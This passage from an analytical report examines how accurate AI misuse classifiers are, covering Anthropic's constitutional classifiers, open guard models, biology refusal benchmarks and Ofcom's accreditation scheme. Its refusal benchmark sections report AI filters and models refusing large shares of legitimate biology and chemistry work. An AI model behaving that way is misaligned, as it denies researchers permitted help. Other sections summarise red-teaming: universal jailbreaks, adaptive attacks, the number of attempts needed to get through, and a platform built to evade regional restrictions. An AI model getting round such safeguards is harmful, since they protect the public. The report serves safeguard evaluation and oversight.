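It would also be hard to tell whether the reviewers were paying attention, because one who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 98% of the time. A manager could check by planting harmful examples among the flags.

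Review helps most when the reviewer has information that the classifier lacked. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The work was planned at a military institute, so Anthropic's staff investigated further. They found that the request had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists and was built to evade Anthropic's regional restrictions. A reviewer who saw only the text of the request could not have discovered that. Extra information has limits, though. Anthropic says it often can't tell a user's intent in highly technical biology.

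### When low precision may be acceptable

A classifier with low precision can still be worth deploying. In the example, the service stops one harmful request for every 53 harmless ones it wrongly flags. If each false flag wastes five minutes of a user's time, stopping one harmful request wastes about four and a half hours. Almost anyone would accept that if the request could lead to a pandemic. Anthropic argues similarly for its broad blocking of biology questions, which it introduced "out of an abundance of caution" because it could no longer rule out that its models would help with dangerous research.

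The argument depends on how much harm the 950 correct flags prevent. Many of the people who sent those requests may be just curious, unable to cause harm, or able to get the same help elsewhere. If only 1 in 1,000 of those requests would otherwise have led to serious harm, the service wrongly flags about 53,000 harmless requests for each case of serious harm it prevents. That might still be worth it for biological weapons, but probably not for minor fraud.

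Accepting low precision also depends on the flag having only mild consequences, since the threshold should be set according to the harm each kind of error does. A regulator that accepts low precision for blocking should therefore say so, and set a separate minimum precision for any flag that leads to a ban or a report.

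## What error rates have been measured for AI misuse classifiers?

Most of the error rates used so far in this report were invented for the examples. Error rates have been measured for a few real systems, but those from AI companies are hard to compare with those from outsiders. The companies have measured how often their classifiers refuse live traffic and how well they resist attacks. Outsiders can't see that traffic, so they have counted refusals on sets of test questions, most of them about biology.

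### Anthropic's first measurements

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check replies as the model wrote them. A language model wrote training examples for both, following a list of permitted and forbidden topics called a constitution. The main results come from three different systems.

| System | Test against attacks | Refusals on live traffic |
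|---|---|---|
| Prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 183 active participants, over 3,000 hours; no attack got answers to all ten target questions | About 44% of traffic |
| Improved version of the prototype | Blocked more of a sample of the recorded attacks than the prototype did | About 1.74% of traffic |
| Version covering chemical weapons only | Success rate of machine-generated attacks fell from 86% to 4.4% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |

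The thousands of hours of testing were therefore done on the prototype, which held up well but refused far too many requests to be usable. The small rise in refusals was measured on the improved version, which resisted attacks better and refused less, although nobody had designed an attack specifically for it.

The drop from 86% to 4.4% was measured on attempts to get answers to the same ten questions about chemical weapons, so it is much weaker evidence about other questions. The figures look precise because the test was large. Anthropic's announcement mentions 10,000 generated prompts, and the paper describes a held-out set of 5,681 that used techniques absent from the training data. Language models did the grading. The researchers chose the classifiers' thresholds using their own collection of attacks, which would bias the result in the classifiers' favor if that collection included the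 test set.

To measure refusals, the researchers took a random sample of 5,000 conversations from free and paying users. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Anthropic said the rise was not statistically significant, but this is weak reassurance, since adding a classifier can hardly reduce refusals and the useful question is how many it adds. If the classifiers blocked 19 conversations that the model would otherwise have answered, the 95% upper bound on the added refusal rate is about 0.56%. The classifiers also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

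In February 2025, Anthropic put a version of its classifier covering chemical weapons online for a week and invited the public to bypass it on eight questions. The 339 people who succeeded on at least one question spent a combined total of roughly 3,700 hours on the challenge. Four of them succeeded on all eight, one with a universal jailbreak, meaning a single approach that worked on every question.

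Nobody managed all eight in the first five days, so if Anthropic had closed the demo then, it would have reported no successes. The participants had some advantages over real attackers, because an automatic grader told them when an answer was good enough and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week. Even so, whether anyone finds a universal jailbreak depends on how many people look and for how long.

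### Four versions compared

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, describes Anthropic's next system, which has two stages. The probe in the first stage multiplies the model's internal activations by learned weights and adds up the results. This adds almost no computation because the model already produces the activations. The probe also averages its score over neighboring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it.

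In a test on live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, where a small language model read the prompt and reply together. The final score weighted the probe at 55% and the language model at 45%. The system counted an exchange as refused only if this score was too high.

The researchers compared this system with three earlier designs. They paid outsiders to attack each one and counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", which they defined as attacks that got useful answers to more than five of eight target questions. An answer was considered useful if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards.

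| Version | Computing cost (first version = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities / attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and credible. The ranking on security is much less certain because it is based on so few successful attempts. The last version's one success in 198,000 attempts has a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 42,000, which is worse than the first version's best estimate of 1 in 53,000. If the two versions were equally easy to break, chance alone would favor the last one by this much about 15% of the time. Even this calculation assumes the attempts were independent, although many came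 from the same people trying variations on one idea.

The contests also differed. Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000 for the two-stage versions, replaced half of the questions and gave participants sample questions with their marking schemes. These changes probably made the later contests a harder test of the classifiers, so the newer versions may be better than the raw counts suggest.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. The one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and no attack got adequate answers to all eight questions. These results call for caution because, according to a footnote, experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks in the third version, with substantial effort and automated tools, even though paid participants had found no attack that got fully detailed answers to every question. The researchers thank the UK AI Security Institute,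 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the nonprofit FAR.AI for attacking various versions, but they don't report what those groups found.

Anthropic's main comparison overstates the drop in refusals. Anthropic describes the final version's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But the 0.38% was an increase in refused conversations, measured on a version that covered only chemical weapons, while the 0.05% is a share of individual queries. The researchers' rebuilt version of the original design refused 0.073% of queries on live traffic, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. The final version also refused more than the two designs before it.

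### What a refusal rate on live traffic can show

The 0.05% figure comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. The classifier ran as a "shadow deployment", which normally means that it scores real requests without acting on them. The researchers measured the share of *all* queries that the system would refuse, although Anthropic's post calls the result a refusal rate "on harmless queries".

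This figure does cap the false positive rate. The classifier can't wrongly refuse more queries than it refuses in total, so if nearly all traffic is harmless, its false positive rate across all users is at most about 0.05%. The cap requires no labels and, unlike the test sets described below, it reflects the requests people really send.

But the figure doesn't measure misses, since a classifier that never refused anything would score 0%. It can also hide a much higher refusal rate in a particular field. For example, if 1 query in 1,000 is about advanced chemistry, a classifier that refused half of those queries and nothing else would have a live refusal rate of 0.05%. The rate could also fall without the classifier improving, if chemists got tired of being refused and stopped asking.

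The classifiers in the 2025 paper wrongly blocked 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a set of school and college exam questions, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level set. In a sample of 1,000 real conversations about chemistry, they blocked 3.4% beyond those the model itself refused. That is about nine times the 0.38 percentage points measured across all traffic. The researchers found that larger classifiers generally did better on the difficult questions, so some of these errors probably come from not understanding the chemistry.

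### Open classifiers on biology tasks

Anyone can download an open classifier and test it without the developer's help. In 2026 LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, tested six open classifiers on 40 routine research tasks and 33 tasks that concealed a biological hazard. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports that the company ran each task three times and took the majority verdict.

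| Classifier | Routine tasks refused | Hazardous tasks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 22 / 40 (55%) | 76% |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 14 / 40 (35%) | not stated |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 11 / 40 (28%) | not stated |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 11 / 40 (28%) | 8 / 33 (24%) |
| Nemotron (NVIDIA) | 12% | 9% |
| Shieldstral (Mistral), at its strictest threshold | more than half | 24% |

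LatchBio did not report 95% intervals, which are wide because there were so few tasks. For Llama Guard 4, the interval is about 38% to 71% for the false positive rate and 11% to 42% for the miss rate. LatchBio's post also gives Nemotron an overall score of roughly 28%, but the rates in its table imply about 52%.

Shieldstral lets users set its threshold, so LatchBio could check every possible setting. A randomly chosen hazardous task had only a 41% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen routine one, compared with the 50% expected from random scoring. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, because the classifier tends to score routine tasks higher than hazardous ones.

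Llama Guard 4 cited its weapons category 34 times when it flagged legitimate research and 3 times when it flagged real hazards. For most of the hazardous tasks it caught, it cited "Code Interpreter Abuse" instead, apparently because they contained scripts or data files. The routine tasks that most classifiers refused tended to mention a well-known disease or pathogen, such as malaria or *Salmonella*.

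The test was hard and in some ways unfair. LatchBio acknowledges that several of the classifiers were built for weapons in general and that only Llama Guard 4's categories explicitly mention biological weapons. Only two of the six classifiers could take a written biosecurity policy, so the other four relied on their own categories. The results are good evidence against using these classifiers to screen specialist biology, but we can infer little from them about how often the classifiers would wrongly flag ordinary users' requests.

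### Commercial systems on biology tasks

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial systems on the larger benchmark from which LatchBio took its tasks. Fourteen experts wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 tasks with a concealed hazard. The researchers tried 16 combinations of model and agent software, running each task three times. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

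Most refusals came from the provider's filter before the model had done any work. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model declined another 4%. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones (correlation 0.91), which suggests the filters were reacting to biological vocabulary in both sets.

The refusal rates on routine tasks only approximate false positive rates, because Wintermute and colleagues say that these tasks are not "perfectly safe" and that a developer might reasonably choose to refuse some of them. The hazards were designed to be hard to spot, so the low catch rates don't apply to obviously hazardous requests. About a tenth of the runs produced no usable result. The researchers counted those as not blocked, so the refusal rates are, if anything, too low. The error bars show one standard error either way, and a 95% interval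 would be about twice as wide.

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) used more tightly controlled questions. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each, changing only the target protein. The benign version might ask for a molecule that binds to an ordinary human protein, while the "dual-use" version asked for one that binds to a dangerous toxin. They gave each of the 141 prompts to 19 models five times and had three other language models classify the replies. A separate set of 15 prompts asked for plainly harmful help.

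| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Plainly harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |

Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly all plainly harmful requests and little benign work, at least when nobody disguised the request. The figures don't separate refusals by filters from refusals by the models themselves. But 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models cited safety policy as the reason, which is consistent with a filter that has a few standard replies.

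Weidener and colleagues did better than most of the other studies by giving 95% intervals, but the intervals are too narrow. They calculated the interval for Opus 4.7 on benign prompts, 70.8% to 81.6%, as if its 235 replies were independent, but the replies came from only 47 prompts. If the model always treated a given prompt the same way, the interval would be about 63% to 86%. Similarly, the 75 refusals out of 75 on the plainly harmful set came from only 15 prompts. Counted as 15 cases, they are compatible with a miss rate of up to 18%.

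Their conclusion about Opus 4.7 also goes further than the data. Benign refusals more than doubled between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and the researchers said this brought no gain in detecting harmful requests. But Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use and plainly harmful prompt, so the test could not have shown a gain. The newer safeguards might be better at catching disguised requests, but the test didn't include any. The researchers' measure of discrimination also counts refusing a dual-use prompt as a success, although those prompts describe legitimate research.

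The unsigned and undated *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports a smaller test of Claude Fable 5 on 120 MMLU exam questions, the first 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of them, including all 15 in high-school biology, one of which was about natural selection in giraffes. The safeguards also blocked 9 of 15 in college chemistry, but none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. An older model, Opus 4.8, answered all 120.

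The test is anonymous, so it deserves less trust than a signed one, but its method is clear and anyone with the questions could repeat it. Even with 15 biology questions, the 95% lower confidence bound on the block rate for similar questions is 82%. A rate that high is consistent with Anthropic's statement that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, since most sessions have nothing to do with biology.

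### What system cards report

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and safety tests. The cards often discuss false refusals, but readers can easily mistake which part of the system is being described. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 reports "very low rates of over-refusal" on prompts related to its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. This seems to describe the model's own answers, so it can be true even if a separate classifier blocks questions about high-school biology. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 similarly reports one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

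According to Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1, the model's classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. This comparison ranks the three but doesn't include an error rate for any of them. On missed misuse, the Fable 5 card describes that model's cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break.

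Comparing Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, gives a more informative number. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's own results, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks weren't about cybersecurity. The safeguards could well have interrupted more than 5.1% of tasks, because a weaker model takes over after a block and may still finish the task.

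The most detailed of these measurements are several models old. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the safeguards on Sonnet 4.5, and by November 2026 Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, whose system card Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### How the studies compare with the forensic standard

PCAST wanted disinterested testers, realistic cases, hidden answers, a stated upper bound on the error rate and at least two studies that agree. Anthropic has the most realistic harmless cases, because it can sample its own traffic, but it has the largest stake in the results. The outside testers don't sell the classifiers, though LatchBio presumably wants AI systems that biologists can use without interruption, as does Weidener's employer, Applied Scientific Intelligence.

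Labeling is a weakness in both of Anthropic's studies. Nobody labeled the live traffic, and Anthropic used language models to judge which attacks had succeeded. In the 2025 public demo, the automatic grader returned a refusal instead of a grade for about 1% of submissions, although Anthropic estimated that fixing the grader's faults would have changed only 0.26% of the outcomes. The outside testers avoided part of this problem by deciding which tasks were harmless before running any of them.

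Two separate groups ran large biology benchmarks with different tasks, and both found that Anthropic's models and GPT-5.5 refused a large share of legitimate biology requests in the first half of 2026. This agreement is the closest thing to replication. No second group has published a comparable check of the 0.05% refusal rate, and an outsider couldn't do one without access to Anthropic's traffic.

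| Study | Independent testers | Representative cases | Blind labels | Stated bound | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | No, though outsiders made some of the attacks | Yes for refusals; no for generated attacks | No labels on traffic; language models graded attacks | 95% intervals | Only by Anthropic, on a rebuilt version |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | No, though outsiders made the attacks | Yes for refusals; unclear for attacks | No labels on traffic; language models graded attacks | None with the main figures | No |
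| LatchBio | Yes | No, difficult biology only | Yes, fixed before the test | None | No |
| Wintermute and colleagues | Yes | No, difficult biology only | Yes, fixed before the test | One standard error | Partly, by Weidener and colleagues |
| Weidener and colleagues | Yes | No, protein design only | Yes, fixed by rule before the test | 95% intervals, but too narrow | Partly, by Wintermute and colleagues |
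| *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* | Apparently, but unsigned | No, exam questions only | Yes, fixed by subject before the test | None | No |

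## How long does a measured error rate stay true?

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a 0.05% refusal rate for one classifier guarding one model during one month. An error rate depends on the requests as well as the software, so it can change even if the software stays the same.

### Four causes of change

A classifier's error rates can change when people start asking about different things. Suppose 1% of harmless requests are about infectious disease, and the classifier wrongly flags 2% of those but only 0.01% of other harmless requests. Its overall false positive rate is 0.03%. If an outbreak raises the share of disease questions to 10%, the rate rises to 0.21%, seven times as high. The miss rate can also change, for example if harmful requests start to arrive in a language that wasn't in the test.

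The meaning of "harmful" can also change. In a July 2026 account of its cybersecurity rules, Anthropic said it wants to stop Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. By this definition, a request can become harmless when a competitor releases a better model.

Suppose a million requests include 1,000 harmful ones, and a classifier catches 900 of these and wrongly flags 500 other requests. If the definition of "harmful" is then narrowed to exclude half of the 1,000, and the classifier caught both halves equally well, 450 correct flags become false positives. The false positive rate nearly doubles, from 0.05% to 0.095%, while the miss rate stays at 10%. Widening the definition usually raises the miss rate instead, because the classifier hasn't learned to recognize the newly included requests.

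An update to the classifier or to the model it guards can raise or lower either error rate. A probe that reads a model's internal activations may need retraining when the model changes. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute points out that a more capable model may understand a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model doesn't. The miss rate then rises even though the monitor hasn't changed.

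Finally, people trying to evade the classifier adapt to it. This *adversarial drift* raises the miss rate. It doesn't directly change the false positive rate, but the fixes made in response often do.

| What changes | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Users' habits | Either way | Either way |
| "Harmful" covers more | Usually falls slightly | Usually rises |
| "Harmful" covers less | Usually rises | Depends on which items drop out |
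| Classifier or guarded model | Either way | Either way |
| Opponents' methods | Rises only through repairs | Rises |

### Opponents who can try again

A measured miss rate is an average over test requests chosen in advance. Suppose two classifiers each miss 100 of 10,000 harmful requests, a rate of 1%. The first classifier's misses have nothing in common, while the second misses every request written in one style. Once attackers discover that style and switch to it, the second classifier's miss rate approaches 100%.

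Even without such a pattern, repeated attempts raise an attacker's overall chance of success. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, gives the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards against chemical misuse. In November 2026 that chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 50 tries on the first model and 12 on the second.

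Real attempts aren't independent. Some requests may fail with every attack in the collection, which makes the calculation too pessimistic, but a person who learns from each refusal will do better than one who picks attacks at random. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) suggests that this learning matters a lot. Across 7,826 harmful aims, the safeguards stopped nearly all attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adjusted to the model's replies.

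Government testers work this way too. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI staff sending thousands of automated prompts to one system until its safeguards failed. They also got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. By December 2025, when it published its *Trends Report*, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Skilled teams have so far been able to get past classifiers eventually, so a regulator learns more by asking how long it takes than whether it can be done.

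### Measuring effort, reach and repair

AISI measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. For two leading systems released six months apart, the time needed to find one for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours. The tester broke the older system with a publicly known method but had to invent one for the newer system.

This progress doesn't extend to every subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) summarizes a talk in which Xander Davies, head of the AISI red team, reported about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A company that reported only its best-defended subject would therefore give a very misleading picture, so a mandate should specify which subject the figure must cover.

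Time to a first success is also an incomplete measure, because attackers usually need more than one answer. If a weapon project requires 20 answers and each takes 7 hours of evasion, the attacker needs 140 hours, but little more than 7 if the first successful method also works on the other 19 requests. Testers should therefore report what share of a fixed set of harmful tasks each successful method works on.

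*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that gives testers a set of harmful requests and plots how many each tester gets answered against the hours spent. Each answer scores from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as one from a model without safeguards). A separate team measures how long it takes to get around an account ban, and the developer adds that time to the curve.

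The developer then estimates how many attackers the delay would put off. Suppose a person sends Q harmful requests a day and needs r answers, which takes r/Q days without safeguards. If evasion takes another E(r) days, the chance of causing harm that the person used to reach after r/Q days now comes later:

chance with safeguards after r/Q + E(r) days = chance without safeguards after r/Q days

For example, 40 requests at two a day take 20 days, and evading the safeguards might add another 30 days. If 300 of 1,000 would-be attackers would persist for 20 days but only 50 would persist for 50 days, the safeguards stop 250 of them from completing the requests. Nobody knows these numbers well, and Clymer and colleagues call their own calculation a "toy model". But to do the calculation, a developer has to state its guesses about attackers, which a miss rate alone leaves out.

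A regulator also needs to know how long a successful attack method keeps working. A system that takes 7 hours to break and one day to repair may well be safer than one that takes 70 hours to break and six months to repair. Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer repairs the system within a month. In their simulation, risk passed the acceptable level about three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was soon enough. They acknowledge that the month is arbitrary and would be too long for harms that an attacker can cause in days. Developers of downloadable models can't repair the copies already in circulation.

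Repair deadlines should depend on how severe an evasion is, and a regulator could set one for each level of a severity scale. Anthropic's draft scale scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it makes possible, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar rating system in November 2026.

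### What a clean test supports

Suppose testers attack a classifier for N hours without success. If successes occur at a constant rate, the rule of three applies with hours in place of cases, so the upper bound is about 3/N successes per hour. After 1,000 hours without a success, the testers' true rate could still be as high as one success every 333 hours on average. If equally skilled people spend 10,000 hours a month attacking the system after launch, the test result is consistent with up to 30 successes a month. To support a rate of at most one a month, the company would need 30,000 hours of testing without a success.

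A single success adds only a little information. If one expert breaks a system after 7 hours, the 95% interval for the average time is about 2 to 280 hours. AISI's comparison is more informative because the two times differ so much. If both systems were equally hard to break, the newer one would take at least 42 times as long in only about 2% of such pairs. The improvement is therefore probably real, though it could be much smaller or larger than fortyfold. AISI may also have picked a pair that showed progress well.

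The bound applies only to testers with the same skill, tools and access. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that outside experts found universal jailbreaks in a version that had held up better against paid participants. The rate can also change over time. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and thousands of hours of earlier manual testing could not have measured resistance to it.

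Cost estimates have the same limits. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes an automated test of four models that counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Finding an attack that worked in every subject cost $58 for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with its toolkit would cost over $14,000. It says this is "not a certificate of safety", and that expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models.

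So a test report should give the hours spent testing, the number of testers, their experience and tools, and how much they worked on the same ideas.

### Repairs and false positives

When somebody finds a way to evade a classifier, the developer usually trains it to flag similar requests, some of which are harmless. The June 2026 repair to Fable 5 caused some ordinary coding requests to be flagged, and Anthropic told Fortune that users "may experience more false positives" as it adapted other classifiers to new threats.

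Suppose a regulator sets a false positive limit of 0.05% and accredits a classifier with a rate of 0.03%, and each later repair adds 0.005 percentage points. After five repairs, the rate is 0.055%, which is over the limit, although each repair looked reasonable and nobody decided to relax the standard. A service with 100 million harmless exchanges a day would then wrongly flag 55,000 of them instead of 30,000.

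Small tests won't reveal the false positives that a single repair adds, because the classifier would make about two in 6,000 harmless requests both before and after the repair. The developer can detect the change much better by running both versions on the same million requests and having people label only those on which the versions disagree. The repair in the example would add about 50 false positives, so people might have to label a hundred requests or so.

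Repairs don't have to raise false positives permanently. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules for its biology classifier before the large drop in blocks in August 2026. It had earlier redesigned part of its safeguards after government testers found a universal jailbreak, instead of just blocking that one method. But such careful work takes time, and a company under pressure will probably release a cruder repair first. It also has less reason to hurry with the refinement, because a few thousand extra false flags a day are less embarrassing than a published jailbreak.

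### Keeping an accreditation current

The simplest remedy is to tie accreditation to a version. The certificate would name the classifier, its threshold, the model it guards and any second check, and would lapse if any of them changed. Such changes can come quickly: Anthropic replaced one of Fable 5's classifiers within three weeks of launch and another within two months. However, the certificate would not lapse when only the users or opponents changed, because the software would stay the same.

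An expiry date covers those changes, but setting one means guessing how fast they happen. A year might be fine for a tool that matches known images and far too long for one that people attack every day. The regulator can add triggers for an early retest, such as a new law, a new language or a sudden change in the share of traffic that the classifier flags. That share is easy to monitor because nobody has to label the traffic. If it rises, someone should check whether the extra flags are correct.

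Random audits of unflagged traffic are the only direct check on misses among real users. They provide weak evidence when harm is rare, as the earlier example of 3,000 clean items out of 10 million showed. An auditor is more likely to find misses by sampling more heavily from items that scored just below the threshold, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. To protect privacy, the sample should be no larger than necessary.

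Hidden test cases, sent through ordinary accounts, show whether an update has broken something that used to work. They can't reveal new evasions, so testing also needs a team that is free to invent attacks. In the plan by Clymer and colleagues, such a team keeps working for as long as the model is available and may search for methods online, as real attackers would.

Companies should also have to report evasions that others find. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* says that most AI labs exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs. Anthropic's program for Fable 5 is more open, since anyone can submit a finding and report it to other affected companies, but it doesn't pay for findings and covers only cybersecurity. Reports to a regulator should stay confidential until a fix is ready, because publishing a method makes it easier to obtain.

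UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) advises developers to plan regular reassessments, then decide whether the evidence and the plan together are sufficient for deployment. A regulator that followed this advice could refuse a classifier with excellent test results if the vendor had no credible way of noticing when those results no longer held.

### Crime laboratories and medical devices

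Forensic proficiency tests follow a fixed schedule. The FBI's quality standards, for example, require DNA analysts to take an external test twice a year. This suits a method that stays much the same but whose users may become careless. It suits a classifier less well, because the software may change completely between two tests.

Since 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a medical device together with a *predetermined change control plan*, which is designed for software that changes. In its guidance for AI devices, finalized in December 2024, the FDA asks the manufacturer to describe the changes it intends to make, how it will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if the device passes the tests in the plan.

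For instance, a company might plan to retrain its tumor-detection software on images from new scanners and promise to release the update only if it still finds 95% of tumors in a reserved test set. A similar plan for a misuse classifier could allow retraining on newly discovered attacks as long as the false positive rate stays under the limit and the classifier still catches the old attacks.

Unlike tumors, attackers can change their methods to evade the software that detects them. A classifier vendor therefore can't list future attacks in its plan the way a device manufacturer can list the scanners it expects to support. The vendor can only describe how it will respond to a new attack, so its plan needs more independent testing after launch than the plan for a typical medical device.

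### When a repair can't wait

Companies can reasonably object that frequent reaccreditation would slow urgent repairs. If approval takes 30 days and 20 people a day use a known evasion, the delay allows 600 more successful evasions. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that updates its classifiers every 24 hours, and no regulator could fully retest 365 versions a year.

Provisional approval would solve much of this problem. The company could release the repair after a quick comparison with the old version, and would then have perhaps 14 days to complete the full false positive test. During that time, a flag from the new version could block a request but not lead to a ban or a police report, so the company could undo most of the damage from a mistake.

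If the repair doubles the false flags from 50,000 to 100,000 a day, users face 700,000 extra ones in the two weeks before the full test is finished. A company could also avoid the full test indefinitely by releasing another urgent repair every 13 days, if each repair restarted the deadline. The deadline should therefore run from the first repair, and the test should compare the current version with the last fully accredited one, so that small increases over several repairs don't go unnoticed.

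A failed test is harder to handle, because withdrawing the repair would restore the vulnerability. The regulator might reasonably keep the repair for a biological weapons classifier and withdraw it for one that looks for minor fraud. Either way, the regulator should publish the new false positive rate and explain why it accepted or rejected that rate.

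## How does the UK decide that a detection tool is accurate enough?

Ofcom knows of no other regulator that has tried to accredit software for detecting terrorism or child abuse content, so it had no accuracy standard to copy. It commissioned research on 11 accreditation schemes in five industries and designed its own. The draft scheme that Ofcom sent to the government grades the evidence a developer submits about its tool but sets no limit on the tool's error rates.

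### From a published standard to an order

As Ofcom describes the power, it has to go through five steps before a service must use a particular tool:

1. Ofcom advises the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, who approves and publishes minimum standards of accuracy.
2. A developer applies for accreditation, and Ofcom or someone it appoints decides whether the product meets the standards.
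3. Ofcom appoints a "skilled person" to report on whether a particular service needs an order and what the order might require.
4. Ofcom sends the provider a Warning Notice, and the provider can object.
5. If Ofcom still considers an order necessary and proportionate, it issues the Technology Notice.

According to A&O Shearman's *Ofcom publishes article detailing its 2026 priorities for online safety*, the provider receives the skilled person's final report with the Warning Notice, so it can respond to the evidence against it.

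A notice can cover only publicly communicated content for terrorism, but it can also cover private messages for child abuse content. Ofcom's other main tool is its codes of practice, which recommend measures that services can adopt to comply with the Act, such as matching public images against known abuse pictures. A code may not recommend software that analyzes private messages. In November 2026, Ofcom announced stronger rules on child abuse material in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026).

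Ofcom can also order a provider to use its "best endeavours" to develop or find technology against child abuse content. That technology must meet the same minimum standards, so the standards matter even if no developer applies for accreditation.

Ofcom's *Consultation* (2024) on the standards ran from 16 December 2024 to 10 March 2025. Ofcom published its advice, with a complete draft of the standards, on 8 May 2026. The government published the final *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* on 4 September. The scores and thresholds below come from the May draft, which the Secretary of State could still change before publication.

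As of early December 2026, Ofcom doesn't seem to have announced any accredited tool or issued any notice. In May, it still hadn't decided whether to accredit tools itself or appoint someone else. PUBLIC, a consultancy, estimated in Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025) that the scheme would take 6 to 14 months to set up and that each accreditation might take another 4 to 9 months. If work began in September 2026, the first accreditation would come between July 2027 and August 2028, and the first order to use an accredited tool would come after that.

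### How the points add up

The Ofcom draft has four principles, called Technical Performance, Fairness, Robustness and Maintainability, with 16 objectives between them. The accreditor asks the developer questions under each objective and grades each answer:

- 5 points if the evidence is "robust and comprehensive"
- 1 point if the evidence has "notable limitations"
- 0 points if the evidence is missing, or appears misleading or inaccurate

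An objective's score is its points as a percentage of the maximum. A principle's score pools all the questions under it, so objectives with more questions count for more. The overall score weights Technical Performance, Fairness and Robustness at 30% each and Maintainability at 10%.

To pass, a tool must score at least 80 out of 100 on the Performance Metrics objective, 40 on every other objective, 60 on each principle and 60 overall. The overall minimum is redundant because the overall score is a weighted average of the four principle scores, so it must be at least 60 if they all are. The weights therefore don't affect which tools pass. A tool that scored 100 on three principles and 59 on Maintainability would fail despite an overall score of 95.9.

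The large gap between 5 points and 1 point makes the other thresholds fairly easy to interpret.

| Required score | Top grades needed if the other answers earn 1 point | Top grades needed if the other answers earn 0 |
|---|---|---|
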